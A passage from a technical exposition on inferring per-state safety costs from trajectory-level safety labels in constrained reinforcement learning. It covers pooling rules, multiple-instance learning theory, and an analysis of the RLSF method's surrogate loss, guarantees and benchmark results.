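A constrained learner adds up costs over a trajectory, so the designer has to decide what the total should mean. Using $p_t$ itself as the cost makes the total the expected number of unsafe states, which is 0.90 for the robot. This holds whether or not the states are independent, if the scores are accurate. Rounding the scores, as Chirra and colleagues do, gives costs of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which happen to be correct here, but it gives scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same cost.

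A designer can write the maximum as a sum by penalizing each step only by the amount it raises the highest score so far. The robot's penalties would then be 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0 and 0, which total 0.60. The learner has to keep track of the running maximum, and after one bad step it can repeat equally bad ones without further penalty.

Attention over features gives the designer only its weights to use as a cost. The weights are useless by themselves because they sum to 1 on every trajectory, so no change of policy can reduce the total. Multiplying them by $P$ makes the total $P$, but the states with the most attention still get most of the cost. With the weights above, the halt would get a higher cost than the collision. Attention over scores has the same problem if the designer uses the products $a_t p_t$, which are 0.075 for the halt and 0.060 for the collision. Using $p_t$ alone avoids this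 problem.

Noisy-OR leads to an additive cost with an exact meaning. Taking the logarithm of the probability that a trajectory is safe turns the product into a sum:

$$c_t = -\log(1-p_t), \qquad \sum_t c_t = -\log \prod_t (1-p_t) = -\log(1-P).$$

The robot's costs are 0.051, 0.105, 0.916, 0.105 and 0.051. They add up to 1.230, so under noisy-OR the probability that the run is safe is $e^{-1.230} \approx 0.292$. To require a 95% chance of safety, the designer would set the cost limit at $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.051$.

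The constraint applies to the average over trajectories, but because $e^{-x}$ is convex, a policy with an average total cost of at most $d$ still has an average probability of safety of at least $e^{-d}$. This guarantee requires undiscounted costs, accurate scores and independent states.

The cost $-\log(1-p_t)$ is almost equal to $p_t$ for small scores but grows without bound as $p_t$ approaches 1, so in practice the designer needs to cap it to keep one overconfident score from dominating training. Like noisy-OR, the total cost is also sensitive to the length of the run. A harmless run of 500 states with a score of 0.01 each has a total cost of 5.03, about a hundred times the limit for 95% safety, whereas rounding the same scores gives a total of zero.

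## When trajectory labels are enough to identify the unsafe states

Every pooling rule fits its scores to the same trajectory labels, so if the labels don't distinguish between two states, any rule's choice between them is a guess. Which states the labels distinguish depends on the trajectories, especially on which states occur together. If a world has only a few states and they recur exactly, logic alone is enough to work out which ones can be distinguished.

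### A world with four states

Suppose an environment has four states, A, B, C and D, and the supervisor follows the any-unsafe-state rule without mistakes. The supervisor marks a trajectory through A and B safe, so both states are safe. The supervisor then marks a trajectory through A, B and C unsafe. At least one of the three must be unsafe, and A and B are safe, so C is unsafe.

Now suppose the second trajectory runs through A, B, C and D. The unsafe state could be C, D or both. More trajectories leave the same three possibilities if each contains both C and D or neither. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give the example of learning what a spoon is from photographs labelled only by whether they contain one. If forks and spoons always appear together, the learner cannot tell which is the spoon.

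The same reasoning works for any number of states. Every state that occurs in a safe trajectory is safe, and we call the rest uncleared. We can prove an uncleared state unsafe from the labels only if some unsafe trajectory contains it and no other uncleared state. Otherwise, every label would still fit if that state were safe and all the other uncleared states were unsafe. We can't prove any uncleared state safe, because every label would also fit if all of them were unsafe.

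This makes some trajectories much more useful than others. To identify the collision as the unsafe step in the delivery robot's run, the supervisor needs safe runs that show the other four steps are safe. Ordinary deliveries do this for the depot, the lobby and the handover, but only a run in which the robot halts without hitting anyone does it for the halt. Further routine deliveries add nothing, but near misses like this one are informative because they share almost every step with an unsafe run.

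If a policy is unsafe in every run, its trajectory labels cannot show that any state is safe. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, use this case to show that bag labels do not generally identify instance labels. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, every bag is positive, and the labels cannot distinguish the two kinds of instance. An untrained agent that crashes every time produces such labels. If a policy is always safe, its labels show that the states it visited are safe but never identify an unsafe one.

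To separate C from D, the designer can look for a run that visits C but not D. If the supervisor marks it safe, C is safe and D is the unsafe state. If the supervisor marks it unsafe, C is unsafe, but D's status is unknown until some run visits D without C. The designer could also cut a trajectory between C and D and have the two segments labelled separately. Neither method is practical in some cases, for example when D is a skid that always follows C within a fraction of a second.

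Even when a safe state occurs in some safe runs, it can take a lot of data to show that the state is safe. If it occurs in 10% of runs and only 5% of those are safe, each run has a 0.5% chance of being a safe run that contains it. It takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Independent states and one-sided noise

A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a learner has to generalise from the states it has seen to similar ones. Learning theory studies when this is possible. A class of classifiers is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough random examples, has a high probability of finding a classifier with a small error.

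Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), reduced multiple-instance learning to a problem that theorists already understood, learning one example at a time from partly wrong labels. The reduction assumes that all the instances come independently from a single distribution. Suppose, then, that each of a trajectory's $T$ states is unsafe with probability $q$, whatever the others are. Pick one state at random from each trajectory and give it the trajectory's label. An unsafe state always gets the label "unsafe", which is correct. A safe state gets the wrong label whenever one of the other $T-1$ states is unsafe, which has probability

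$$\eta = 1-(1-q)^{T-1}.$$

The noise is one-sided because only safe states get wrong labels. The noise rate is the same for every safe state because the other states in its trajectory are independent of it. With $q = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, safe states are labeled "unsafe" 63% of the time and unsafe states 100% of the time. A learner that can estimate these rates can tell safe states from unsafe ones, even though most of the safe states' labels are wrong.

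By this argument, any class that is efficiently learnable with one-sided random noise is also efficiently learnable from bags of independent instances. As Blum and Kalai note, this covers every class that is learnable when noise affects both labels, and some others. But the gap between the two rates shrinks quickly as trajectories get longer. For 500 states and the same $q$, safe states are labeled "unsafe" 99.3% of the time.

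Blum and Kalai also give a faster method for classifiers that are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. It needs about $d^2 r/\varepsilon^2$ labelled bags, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features, $r$ the number of instances in a bag and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. Under this bound, trajectories twice as long require about twice as many labels.

### Why consecutive states break the reduction

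The steps of a trajectory depend on one another, so the noise in copied labels differs from one safe state to another.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs and collides in 100 of them. It crosses the lobby on every run, so the lobby inherits the label "unsafe" 10% of the time. It halts after each collision and also on 25 harmless runs, to let people pass, so the halt inherits that label in 100 of 125 cases, or 80%. If the robot had never halted on a harmless run, the halt would inherit it 100% of the time, the same as the collision.

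Doran and Ray replace independence with a weaker condition. They treat each bag as a distribution of its own, from which the instances come, and define $c(x)$ as the probability that a bag is positive, given that instance $x$ came from it. For a positive instance $c(x) = 1$. They require a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$c(x) \le 1-\gamma \quad \text{for every negative instance } x.$$

For every safe state, at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its occurrences must be in safe trajectories. For the robot, the halt has the lowest such fraction, so $\gamma = 0.2$. Under this condition, Doran and Ray prove that accurate instance classifiers are learnable, which they describe as the first such positive result since Blum and Kalai's.

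Doran and Ray point out that instance labels can still be learned when some positive bags contain no positive instance, so an occasional unsafe label on a harmless run is not a problem in principle. A safe label on a run with a collision is more serious, because it breaks the premise that unsafe states never occur in safe trajectories.

### How many labelled trajectories a learner needs

Sabato and Tishby drop the independence assumption altogether and ask how many labelled bags a learner needs. Their answer uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to it. If classifiers of single instances have VC dimension $d$ and no bag has more than $r$ instances, the corresponding classifiers of bags have a VC dimension of at most

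$$\max\{16,\; 2d\log_2(2er)\}.$$

If two instance classifiers give a bag different labels, they must also give different labels to some instance in it. The number of ways to label $m$ bags is therefore no larger than the number of ways to label the $rm$ instances inside them, which a standard result limits to $(erm/d)^d$. A class needs $2^m$ labellings to label $m$ bags in every possible way, and this soon exceeds the limit as $m$ grows.

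For $d = 10$, the bound is about 95 for trajectories of 5 states and 228 for trajectories of 500, so making the trajectories a hundred times longer multiplies the bound by only 2.4. Sabato and Tishby also show that the logarithm is unavoidable in general, because with linear classifiers on $n$ features and the any-unsafe-state rule, the VC dimension is at least $\lfloor n/3\rfloor\lfloor\log_2 2r\rfloor$.

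This is encouraging for anyone who collects labels on long runs, but it applies only to predicting labels for new trajectories. If C and D always occur together, no number of labels can distinguish them.

Enough data also doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. Sabato and Tishby recount a result by Auer and colleagues that, when the instances in a bag depend on one another, no algorithm can find a good box in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of features unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Other classes are easier to learn. Sabato and Tishby turn any efficient learner that copes with one-sided errors into an efficient learner for bags. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) gives efficient algorithms for dependent instances when the instance classifier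 is a linear separator with a margin or a network of depth two. Both results again concern bag labels.

### Which pooling rules are learnable for instances

Jang and Kwon ask which neural pooling methods can learn to label instances, assuming these methods can already learn to label bags. They distinguish bags of independent instances from general bags, whose instances may depend on one another. For bags of independent instances, they require the lowest achievable error on bags to equal the sum of the lowest achievable errors on the separate instances. For general bags, they require it to equal a weighted sum of those errors, with weights that add up to one. They also require the prediction for an instance to use only that instance's features. They derive the following results from these conditions.

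| What the network pools | Independent instances | General bags |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, by maximum or mean | learnable | not learnable |
| Features, by maximum or mean | not learnable | not learnable |
| Features, by attention | not learnable | not learnable |
| Scores computed from attention-weighted features | not learnable | not learnable |
| Scores, by attention | learnable | learnable |

Only attention over scores, which Jang and Kwon call conjunctive pooling, passes in both columns. This is surprising because the rule can hide a false alarm by moving weight away from it, and because no rule can separate C from D.

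The conflict arises because Jang and Kwon measure the error on an instance by comparing its prediction with the bag's label, not with the instance's own hidden label. If the robot halts only after collisions, a classifier that calls the halt unsafe has no error by this measure, even though halting is harmless. "Learnable for instances" therefore means that the method can find the best prediction of the trajectory's label from one state, which is weaker than finding the unsafe states.

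Jang and Kwon's setup also creates the need for attention in general bags, because it defines a general bag as a weighted mixture of its instances, which a rule without weights cannot fit. The any-unsafe-state rule involves no such weights, and Sabato and Tishby's bounds cover the maximum however strongly the instances depend on one another. The proof for general bags also has a gap, because it uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which requires a limit on how far each term can vary, but in place of those limits it uses average errors that it assumes are zero.

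The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems, particularly on memory. They measured how well a network ranked the time steps of synthetic time series by importance, with 1 as a perfect score. A network without memory scored 0.676. When a recurrent layer fed into the predictions for single steps, the score fell to 0.523, but when it fed only into the attention weights, the score rose to 0.714. This gives a designer who wants to locate unsafe states some reason to keep information about other steps out of the state scores, unless the danger of a state depends on what came before.

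### The theorem for softmax weighting

Jia and colleagues prove a more direct result, which compares the scores with the true instance labels. Their theorem covers the softmax-weighted average with a temperature $\alpha$, the inverse of the sharpness $r$, so a low temperature brings the rule close to max.

The theorem needs a condition on how safe states are spread over trajectories. For a set $S$ of states, let $\mathcal C^+(S)$ be the unsafe trajectories that contain at least one state from $S$, and let $\mathcal C^-(S)$ be the safe trajectories that do. The M-assumption says that there is a constant $M$ such that

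$$\frac{\mathbb P(\mathcal C^+(S))}{\mathbb P(\mathcal C^-(S))} \le M$$

for every set $S$ of safe states that occurs with positive probability. In the robot's 1,000 runs, the ratio is 100/900 for the lobby and 100/25 for the halt, so $M = 4$.

For a single state, this is Doran and Ray's condition in another form, with $M = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. A set can have a higher ratio than any of its members. Suppose each of five safe states occurs in four unsafe trajectories of its own, and a single safe trajectory contains all five. If all the trajectories are equally likely, each state has a ratio of 4, but the set has a ratio of 20. If safe trajectories have at most $N$ states, a set's ratio is at most $N$ times the largest ratio among its members, because each safe trajectory can contain at most $N$ of them.

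Suppose the M-assumption holds, the labels follow the any-unsafe-state rule, and no trajectory has more than $N$ states. Jia and colleagues prove that at a low enough temperature, only the true state labels minimise the expected cross-entropy loss, except on states that occur with probability zero. They also prove that if the expected loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, the classifiers converge in probability to the true labels.

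Raising an unsafe state's score to 1 always lowers the loss, because the state occurs only in unsafe trajectories and a higher score increases $P$ in each of them. False alarms take more work. Even with perfect scores, the weighted average on an unsafe trajectory stays a little below 1, because the safe states keep some weight. A model can close this gap by scoring a safe state near 1 too. Let $u$ be the solution of $ue^u = (N-1)/e$. The false alarm saves at most $-\log(1-\alpha u)$ on each unsafe trajectory where it occurs, and costs at least $-\log(\alpha(2u+1))$ on each safe one. By the M-assumption there are at most $M$ times as many of the former, so the false alarm cannot pay if

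$$-M\log(1-\alpha u) < -\log\big(\alpha(2u+1)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha < \frac{1}{2(u+1)}.$$

Milder false alarms don't pay either, because they drag the average down even on unsafe trajectories.

For the robot, $N = 5$ and $M = 4$, which gives $u \approx 0.72$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the saving is at most $4 \times 0.155 = 0.62$ for every 0.72 that the false alarm costs, so the theorem applies. The sharpness $r = 1/\alpha$ must exceed these values for the proof to go through:

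| Longest trajectory | $M = 4$ | $M = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 states | 4.7 | 29 |
| 500 states | 20 | 141 |

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a somewhat higher temperature might still work. The conditions exclude temperatures of one half or more for trajectories of any length, so the theorem does not cover Jia and colleagues' main experiments, which used a temperature of 1.

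### What the M-assumption rules out

If C and D occur only together and only in unsafe trajectories, the softmax-weighted average has its lowest loss when both score 1. Logic alone cannot show that both are unsafe, and the theorem does so only by relying on the M-assumption, which requires every safe state that occurs at all to occur in some safe trajectories. If D is in fact harmless, its ratio is infinite and the assumption fails, but the model still scores D as unsafe.

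For example, a corridor that always precedes a crash violates the assumption. The model would learn to treat the corridor as unsafe, and the constrained learner would avoid it, even if the robot could drive through it safely at half the speed. If instead one trip in a hundred through the corridor is safe, its ratio is 99, and the theorem applies if the sharpness is high enough.

States just before a crash are harder to classify. Once a car can no longer stop in time, every continuation is unsafe, so the labels cannot distinguish the danger of the impact from that of the last second before it. Marking the whole second as unsafe may be useful because it gives the learner an earlier warning. But at ten decisions a second, one crash then counts as ten unsafe states, and the designer has to set the limit on unsafe states accordingly.

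The mathematical solutions that Jia and colleagues study can also violate the assumption. If a language model fails a hard problem on every attempt, even the instances that contain only correct first steps occur only in wrong solutions, just as the safe states of an agent that always crashes occur only in trajectories that end in a crash.

$M$ also depends on the policy that collected the data. The depot occurs in every run, so its ratio is the number of unsafe runs divided by the number of safe ones. For a policy that crashes in 99% of its runs, $M$ is at least 99. A designer can reduce $M$ by giving safe trajectories more weight in the loss. Counting each safe trajectory 25 times would reduce $M$ from 100 to 4 and, for trajectories of 500 states, the required sharpness from 141 to 20. Weighting does not help with a state that has never occurred in a safe trajectory.

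Max and noisy-OR need a weaker condition than a finite $M$. With perfect scores, both predict every label with certainty, so the loss is zero. Any other scores with zero loss must also be zero on every state in a safe trajectory. If each safe state occurs in safe trajectories with positive probability, neither rule flags a safe state when its loss is minimized. Both can still miss an unsafe state that always occurs alongside another unsafe state, because a single score of 1 is enough to predict an unsafe label with certainty. With the softmax-weighted average, raising the second score still lowers the loss, which is why its minimum is unique.

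### Low temperature and usable gradients

The theorem describes the minimum of the expected loss, assuming unlimited data and a classifier that can give any score to any state. It does not show that training reaches this minimum, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also needs a low temperature, which can make training harder.

Suppose the robot hits two people in one run, and its five steps score 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. At $r = 5$, the two collisions have weights of 0.55 and 0.33, and training on an unsafe label raises both scores. At $r = 20$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The second collision's score is now more than $1/r$ below $P$, so the full gradient pushes it down. Treating the weights as constants in the gradient prevents this reversal without changing the loss, but the second collision still gets only 12% of the weight. At $r = 141$, it gets less than a millionth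 of the weight, and training is practically the same as with max pooling.

A high temperature spreads the gradient over more states, but it also lets false alarms lower the loss. At $r = 1$, perfect scores on a five-step run with one collision give $P = 0.40$ and a loss of 0.90. The model can reduce this loss to zero by scoring all five steps as unsafe, and those false alarms raise the loss only on safe trajectories that contain the same steps. At $r = 5$, perfect scores give a loss of 0.03.

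The designer cannot calculate the right temperature from the theorem, because $M$ depends on which states are safe, which is what the model is meant to infer. Held-out trajectory labels aren't enough to choose it either, since a model can predict them well without identifying any unsafe states. Jia and colleagues chose their temperature using human-marked errors.

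## Simulated tasks labelled unsafe when any state is unsafe

In a simulated task, a script can apply the any-unsafe-state rule without mistakes, so any error in the learned costs comes from the learning method or the choice of trajectories. Chirra and colleagues used scripted labels in simulated tasks when they introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) at NeurIPS 2024. RLSF alternates between two stages. First, it runs the current policy, and an evaluator labels some of the resulting trajectories. Then it refits a cost model to the stored labels and improves the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained learner that adjusts the weight $\lambda$ on cost as it trains.

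The evaluator labels a segment of $k$ states unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. When $k$ is the length of the trajectory, each trajectory gets a single label.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also applies this rule to software agents. It trains agents to operate a desktop computer and plants hazards such as phishing pages and deceptive pop-ups in their tasks. A script checks the computer after every action and labels the whole trajectory unsafe once the agent triggers a hazard, even if the agent later undoes the damage. A check of the final state alone would miss a hazard whose damage had been undone. Because the script already identifies the step that triggered the hazard, that step doesn't need to be inferred from the trajectory's label, and the paper doesn't learn a per-state cost.

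### From noisy-OR to copied labels

RLSF starts from the noisy-OR likelihood. Because its gradients are unstable on long segments, Chirra and colleagues make one substitution in the loss for unsafe segments:

$$-\log\Big(1-\prod_t (1-p_t)\Big) \quad\text{becomes}\quad -\log \prod_t p_t = -\sum_t \log p_t .$$

The original expression uses the probability that at least one state was unsafe, while its replacement, called the surrogate loss, uses the probability that all of them were. The loss for safe segments stays the same, $-\sum_t\log(1-p_t)$.

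Since both losses are now sums over single states, training becomes ordinary classification. RLSF copies each segment's label to every state in it, draws states at random and fits the network to the copied labels. An unsafe label gives each state a push of $1-p_t$, regardless of the other states' scores. If 100 states all have a score of 0.5, each gets a push of 0.5, whereas under noisy-OR each would get almost none.

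The surrogate is not strictly a pooling rule, because it doesn't produce a single probability for the label. With the delivery robot's scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, it uses a probability of 0.292 for a safe label and 0.000015 for an unsafe one.

Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the noisy-OR loss, so reducing it also limits the noisy-OR loss. The bound holds because a product of scores cannot exceed the largest score, which cannot exceed the noisy-OR probability. But the bound is useless when the scores are correct. If only the third of five steps is unsafe, the correct scores are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The noisy-OR loss is then zero, but the surrogate loss is infinite because it also penalizes low scores for the four harmless steps.

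The paper's appendix compares the two losses only by the size of their gradients over a few training steps. The noisy-OR gradients started large and quickly vanished or exploded, while the surrogate's stayed stable. Part of the difference may come from scale, since noisy-OR adds up the gradients from a whole segment and the surrogate trains on random batches of states. Because the paper doesn't compare the costs or policies that the two losses produce, its experiments don't show whether noisy-OR would have done better with lower starting scores, which prevent the initial stall.

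### A majority vote on each state

Suppose a state appears $n_u$ times in unsafe segments and $n_s$ times in safe ones. If the network can give the state any score, the state's part of the surrogate loss is

$$-n_u\log p - n_s\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $n_u/p = n_s/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{n_u}{n_u+n_s}, \qquad 1-p = \frac{n_s}{n_u+n_s}.$$

RLSF estimates the probability that a state is safe as the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. It rounds this share at one half to get the cost, so a state is treated as unsafe if most of its appearances are in unsafe segments.

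Suppose the delivery robot makes ten runs, and seven of them include a collision. Every run begins with the same harmless step, leaving the depot. Three of the ten runs are labelled safe, so the step's estimated probability of being safe is 0.3, its state score is 0.7 and its cost is 1. Yet under the any-unsafe-state rule, a single safe run is enough to prove the step harmless. Noisy-OR would give the step a score of zero at its minimum loss.

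Chirra and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as more data come in, but that depends on whether later runs are safer. If the robot keeps colliding in 70% of its runs, leaving the depot will still score 0.7 after ten thousand runs.

Training can bring this about, because the policy changes, but it can also preserve the cost model's mistakes. A policy avoids states that the model wrongly flags as unsafe, so it never collects the safe labels that would correct the error. If the model wrongly treats a state as safe, the policy keeps visiting it, and new labels expose the error. When Chirra and colleagues shrank the store of labelled steps to 100,000, about two rounds of data, policies became too cautious. They suspect the cause was this avoidance of wrongly flagged states, together with the loss of older labels.

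Chirra and colleagues say in their slides that the method assumes each safe state receives a safe label at least once. This would be enough for max or noisy-OR when their loss is minimized, but a majority vote needs at least half of each safe state's appearances to be in safe segments. In Doran and Ray's terms, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.5. The halt in the earlier example has $\gamma = 0.2$, so a majority vote would give it a cost of 1.

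Raising the threshold to 0.9 would separate the collision from the halt, which scores 0.8, and from leaving the depot, which scores 0.7. With perfect labels, an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the surrogate's optimal score for it is exactly 1. But a network seldom reaches its optimum exactly, and a labeller who misses some violations lowers the scores of truly unsafe states. Such errors are less likely to push an unsafe state below a threshold of 0.5.

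### The guarantee and its conditions

At the surrogate's optimum, the rounded cost $\hat c_t$ is 1 on every unsafe state, just like the true cost $c_t$. The two differ only on harmless states that lose the vote. For any policy $\pi$, leaving out discounting,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat c_t\Big] - \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] = \mathbb E_\pi\big[\text{number of harmless steps with } \hat c_t = 1\big].$$

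The right-hand side is the bias of the learned cost. Because it is never negative, a policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. Chirra and colleagues state this as a guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the policy is useful, since a cost model that flagged every state would also satisfy it. Suppose the limit is zero and the model wrongly flags leaving the depot. Every run that leaves the depot then has a cost of at least 1, so no policy that leaves it can meet the limit. The learner keeps raising $\lambda$, which gives reward less and less weight, until there are enough safe runs relative to unsafe ones to correct the model.

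The proof also assumes that every state has appeared in the labelled data. If a state has never appeared, the formula for its score divides zero by zero. A network will still produce a score by generalising from similar states, but that score may be low even if the state is unsafe. This is a practical problem because a policy that is still learning keeps reaching new states.

RLSF addresses the problem by choosing which trajectories to label. It groups similar situations with a hash function and sends a trajectory to the evaluator only if it contains enough situations that no labelled trajectory has covered. It therefore sends fewer trajectories as the policy stabilizes. In a comparison over three seeds (independent training runs), this method used about 1,950 labelled trajectories and outperformed random selection and selection by the model's uncertainty, which each used 2,000.

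However, the hash covers only situations, because Chirra and colleagues found that including actions hurt performance. The guarantee needs coverage of both. For example, a robot may have waited at the top of a staircase in many labelled runs without ever having driven forward there. Novelty-based querying also doesn't balance the votes. If the early policies are the dangerous ones, most labels will come from dangerous runs, and common harmless states will look more dangerous than they would in a sample of all the runs.

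The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator never misses a violation, though the majority vote tolerates some misses. If the evaluator misses 30% of collisions and nothing else in those runs is unsafe, the collision's score drops from 1 to 0.7, which still rounds to a cost of 1. Under strict logic, a single miss would be enough to classify collisions as safe. But if the evaluator overlooks most violations of one kind, such as light scrapes against a wall, the model will learn that they are safe. Chirra and colleagues didn't test this, because they generated all their labels with a script that reads the true cost.

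### Results with one label per trajectory

Chirra and colleagues used whole-trajectory labels on seven tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. In Point Circle and Car Circle, a robot earns reward for driving around a circle but must stay between two boundary lines. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated legged robots that should run fast without exceeding half the top speed of an unconstrained agent. Blocked Swimmer must not swim past a certain point. An episode lasts 500 steps in the Circle tasks and 1,000 in the others.

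The table compares, on six of these tasks, RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. The violation rate is the percentage of steps that break the constraint.

| Task | Trajectories labelled for RLSF | Return, known cost | Return, RLSF | Violation rate, known cost | Violation rate, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.40% | 1.90% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
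| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 3.91% | 0.01% |

RLSF's return ranged from 65% of the known-cost return in Car Circle to 94% in Walker2d. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage, because its figures are means over six seeds, while the known-cost figures come from the best run.

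On five of the six tasks, RLSF broke the constraint on fewer than 1% of steps. In Point Circle it spent about 9.5 of 500 steps outside the lines, compared with 2 for the learner that knew the cost. The limit was zero, so under the guarantee a policy that met the learned limit would not have broken the constraint at all. Either the policy exceeded that limit or the cost model missed some violations, and the violation rates don't show which. The known-cost learner didn't reach zero either, so imperfect optimisation probably explains some of the violations.

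Two other methods learned from safety labels without estimating a cost for each state. Self Imitation Safe Reinforcement Learning (SIM) imitates trajectories that are both safe and rewarding and steers away from bad ones. Safe Distribution Matching (SDM) does the same but sorts trajectories by safety alone and treats reward separately. Both had labels for every trajectory, on the order of ten thousand, and still did worse than RLSF, which does estimate these costs. In Point Circle, SDM matched RLSF's return but violated the constraint on 11.4% of steps. In HalfCheetah, SDM's return was 3,032 with a violation rate of 59.4%, while SIM had no violations but a return of only 257.

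The tasks also suit the majority vote. A legged robot that hasn't yet learned to run stays below the speed limit, so early training should supply plenty of safe labels for ordinary movements. Whether a state is unsafe also depends on only one quantity, such as speed or position, so a network can generalise easily.

Haroon and Fleming found similar tasks easy to learn from coarse labels. They trained a classifier on only 50 to 400 trajectory labels, which recorded whether a run had exceeded its budget, and used its scores to select trajectories for imitation. The resulting policies were safe on 11 to 13 of 15 tasks. This is weaker evidence about per-state costs, because they averaged the scores over whole trajectories, which hides many errors on single states.

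### Where the experiments needed a label for every state

Chirra and colleagues set the segment length to one in their harder tasks, so every state had its own label and these tasks do not test trajectory labels. In Goal and Push, a robot has to avoid obstacles while reaching a target or pushing a block to it, and in Driver, a car drives through highway traffic.

In Point Goal, RLSF earned a return of 24.7, close to the 26.2 of the learner given the true costs, and kept its cost at 35.1, under the limit of 40. But it needed labels on 7,892 trajectories, compared with 890 in Point Circle. At 1,000 steps per trajectory, Point Goal took about 7.9 million labels, which a script can provide but a human evaluator can't.

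According to Chirra and colleagues, long segments cause different problems in the two kinds of task. In Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so an unsafe label on a long segment also covers many harmless steps. When they tried longer segments, the learned cost was overestimated by much more in Point Goal than in Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly. In Driver, an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving no safe labels to show which states were safe.

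Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, later found the same overestimation under budget labels. When they reran RLSF on Goal, the learned cost was 89.5 and the true cost was 8.2.

### Reusing the cost model and loosening the limit

A cost model learned from one robot's labels can help train another robot. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with the simple Point robot, leaving the robot's own acceleration and velocity out of the model's inputs. They then used the frozen model to train Doggo, a robot with a different body, from scratch. On the Circle task, where the original labels covered whole trajectories, Doggo's return was 2.00 and its violation rate was 0.18%, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when it was trained with the true cost. One would expect lower return and fewer violations from an overly cautious cost model,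 though with three seeds the difference in return is not very certain. A similar test on the Goal task used per-state labels.

To counteract the caution, Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant $\delta$ to the cost limit. In Car Circle, where RLSF had fallen furthest behind, larger values of $\delta$ gave better results. If leaving the depot adds a false cost of 1 to every run, for example, $\delta = 1$ cancels it exactly. The guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the bias, which the designer doesn't know. The bias also changes with the policy. If a robot learns to avoid the falsely flagged states, the higher limit leaves room for real violations.

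### Choosing the segment length

Segment length controls a trade-off between the number of labels and the number of false alarms. Chirra and colleagues recommend shorter segments for tasks with long episodes and rare violations. Suppose each state is unsafe with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A safe state in a segment of $k$ states then appears under an unsafe label with probability $1-0.99^{k-1}$, which is also the state's score at the surrogate's optimum.

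| Segment length | Labels for a 1,000-step run | Score of a harmless state | Cost after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | above 0.999 | 1 |

With segments of up to 69 states, the learned costs are all correct. At 70 states, every harmless state crosses the threshold at once, and the model calls everything unsafe. Real tasks don't change this abruptly, because harmless states differ in how often they share a segment with unsafe ones. But the example shows that a designer can save a large share of the labels by using longer segments, without losing accuracy, and that slightly longer segments can then make the model useless.

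The limit on segment length depends more on how often bursts of unsafe states begin than on how many states are unsafe. If the same 1% of unsafe states come in bursts of ten, a burst starts on only about 0.1% of steps, and segments can be about 690 states long. The limit also rises as the policy becomes safer, so a designer could start with short segments and lengthen them during training. In Driver, this might have allowed coarser labels once the car had stopped crashing constantly.

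There is a more general theory of segment length for a different kind of labeller. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each run into $m$ equal segments and assume that the probability of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. They measure regret, the total reward that the learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. For a run of $H$ steps with rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ in size, their bound on the regret contains the factor

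$$\exp\Big(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\Big).$$

If $Hr_{\max} = 10$, the factor is 148 for one label per run, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, so no algorithm can avoid it in general. The factor arises because the logistic function is flat at both ends. A long segment can have a total so large or so small that its label is almost always the same, and the label then gives little information about any one action. If the labeller reports the total itself instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, extra segments barely help.

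*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence in its regret bound when the reward is a linear function of features. Neither analysis covers the any-unsafe-state rule, because both sum rewards over steps, which lets good steps make up for bad ones. But labels that are almost always the same are a problem under both rules, as the Driver task shows.

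Segments need not have equal lengths either. Stop-feedback cuts each unsafe run at its first unsafe step. Gelo and colleagues use this signal to estimate a cost for every step. They train a network with memory to predict at each step, from the run so far, whether the whole run is unsafe. A step's cost is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the last step makes the costs of each recorded run add up to its label.

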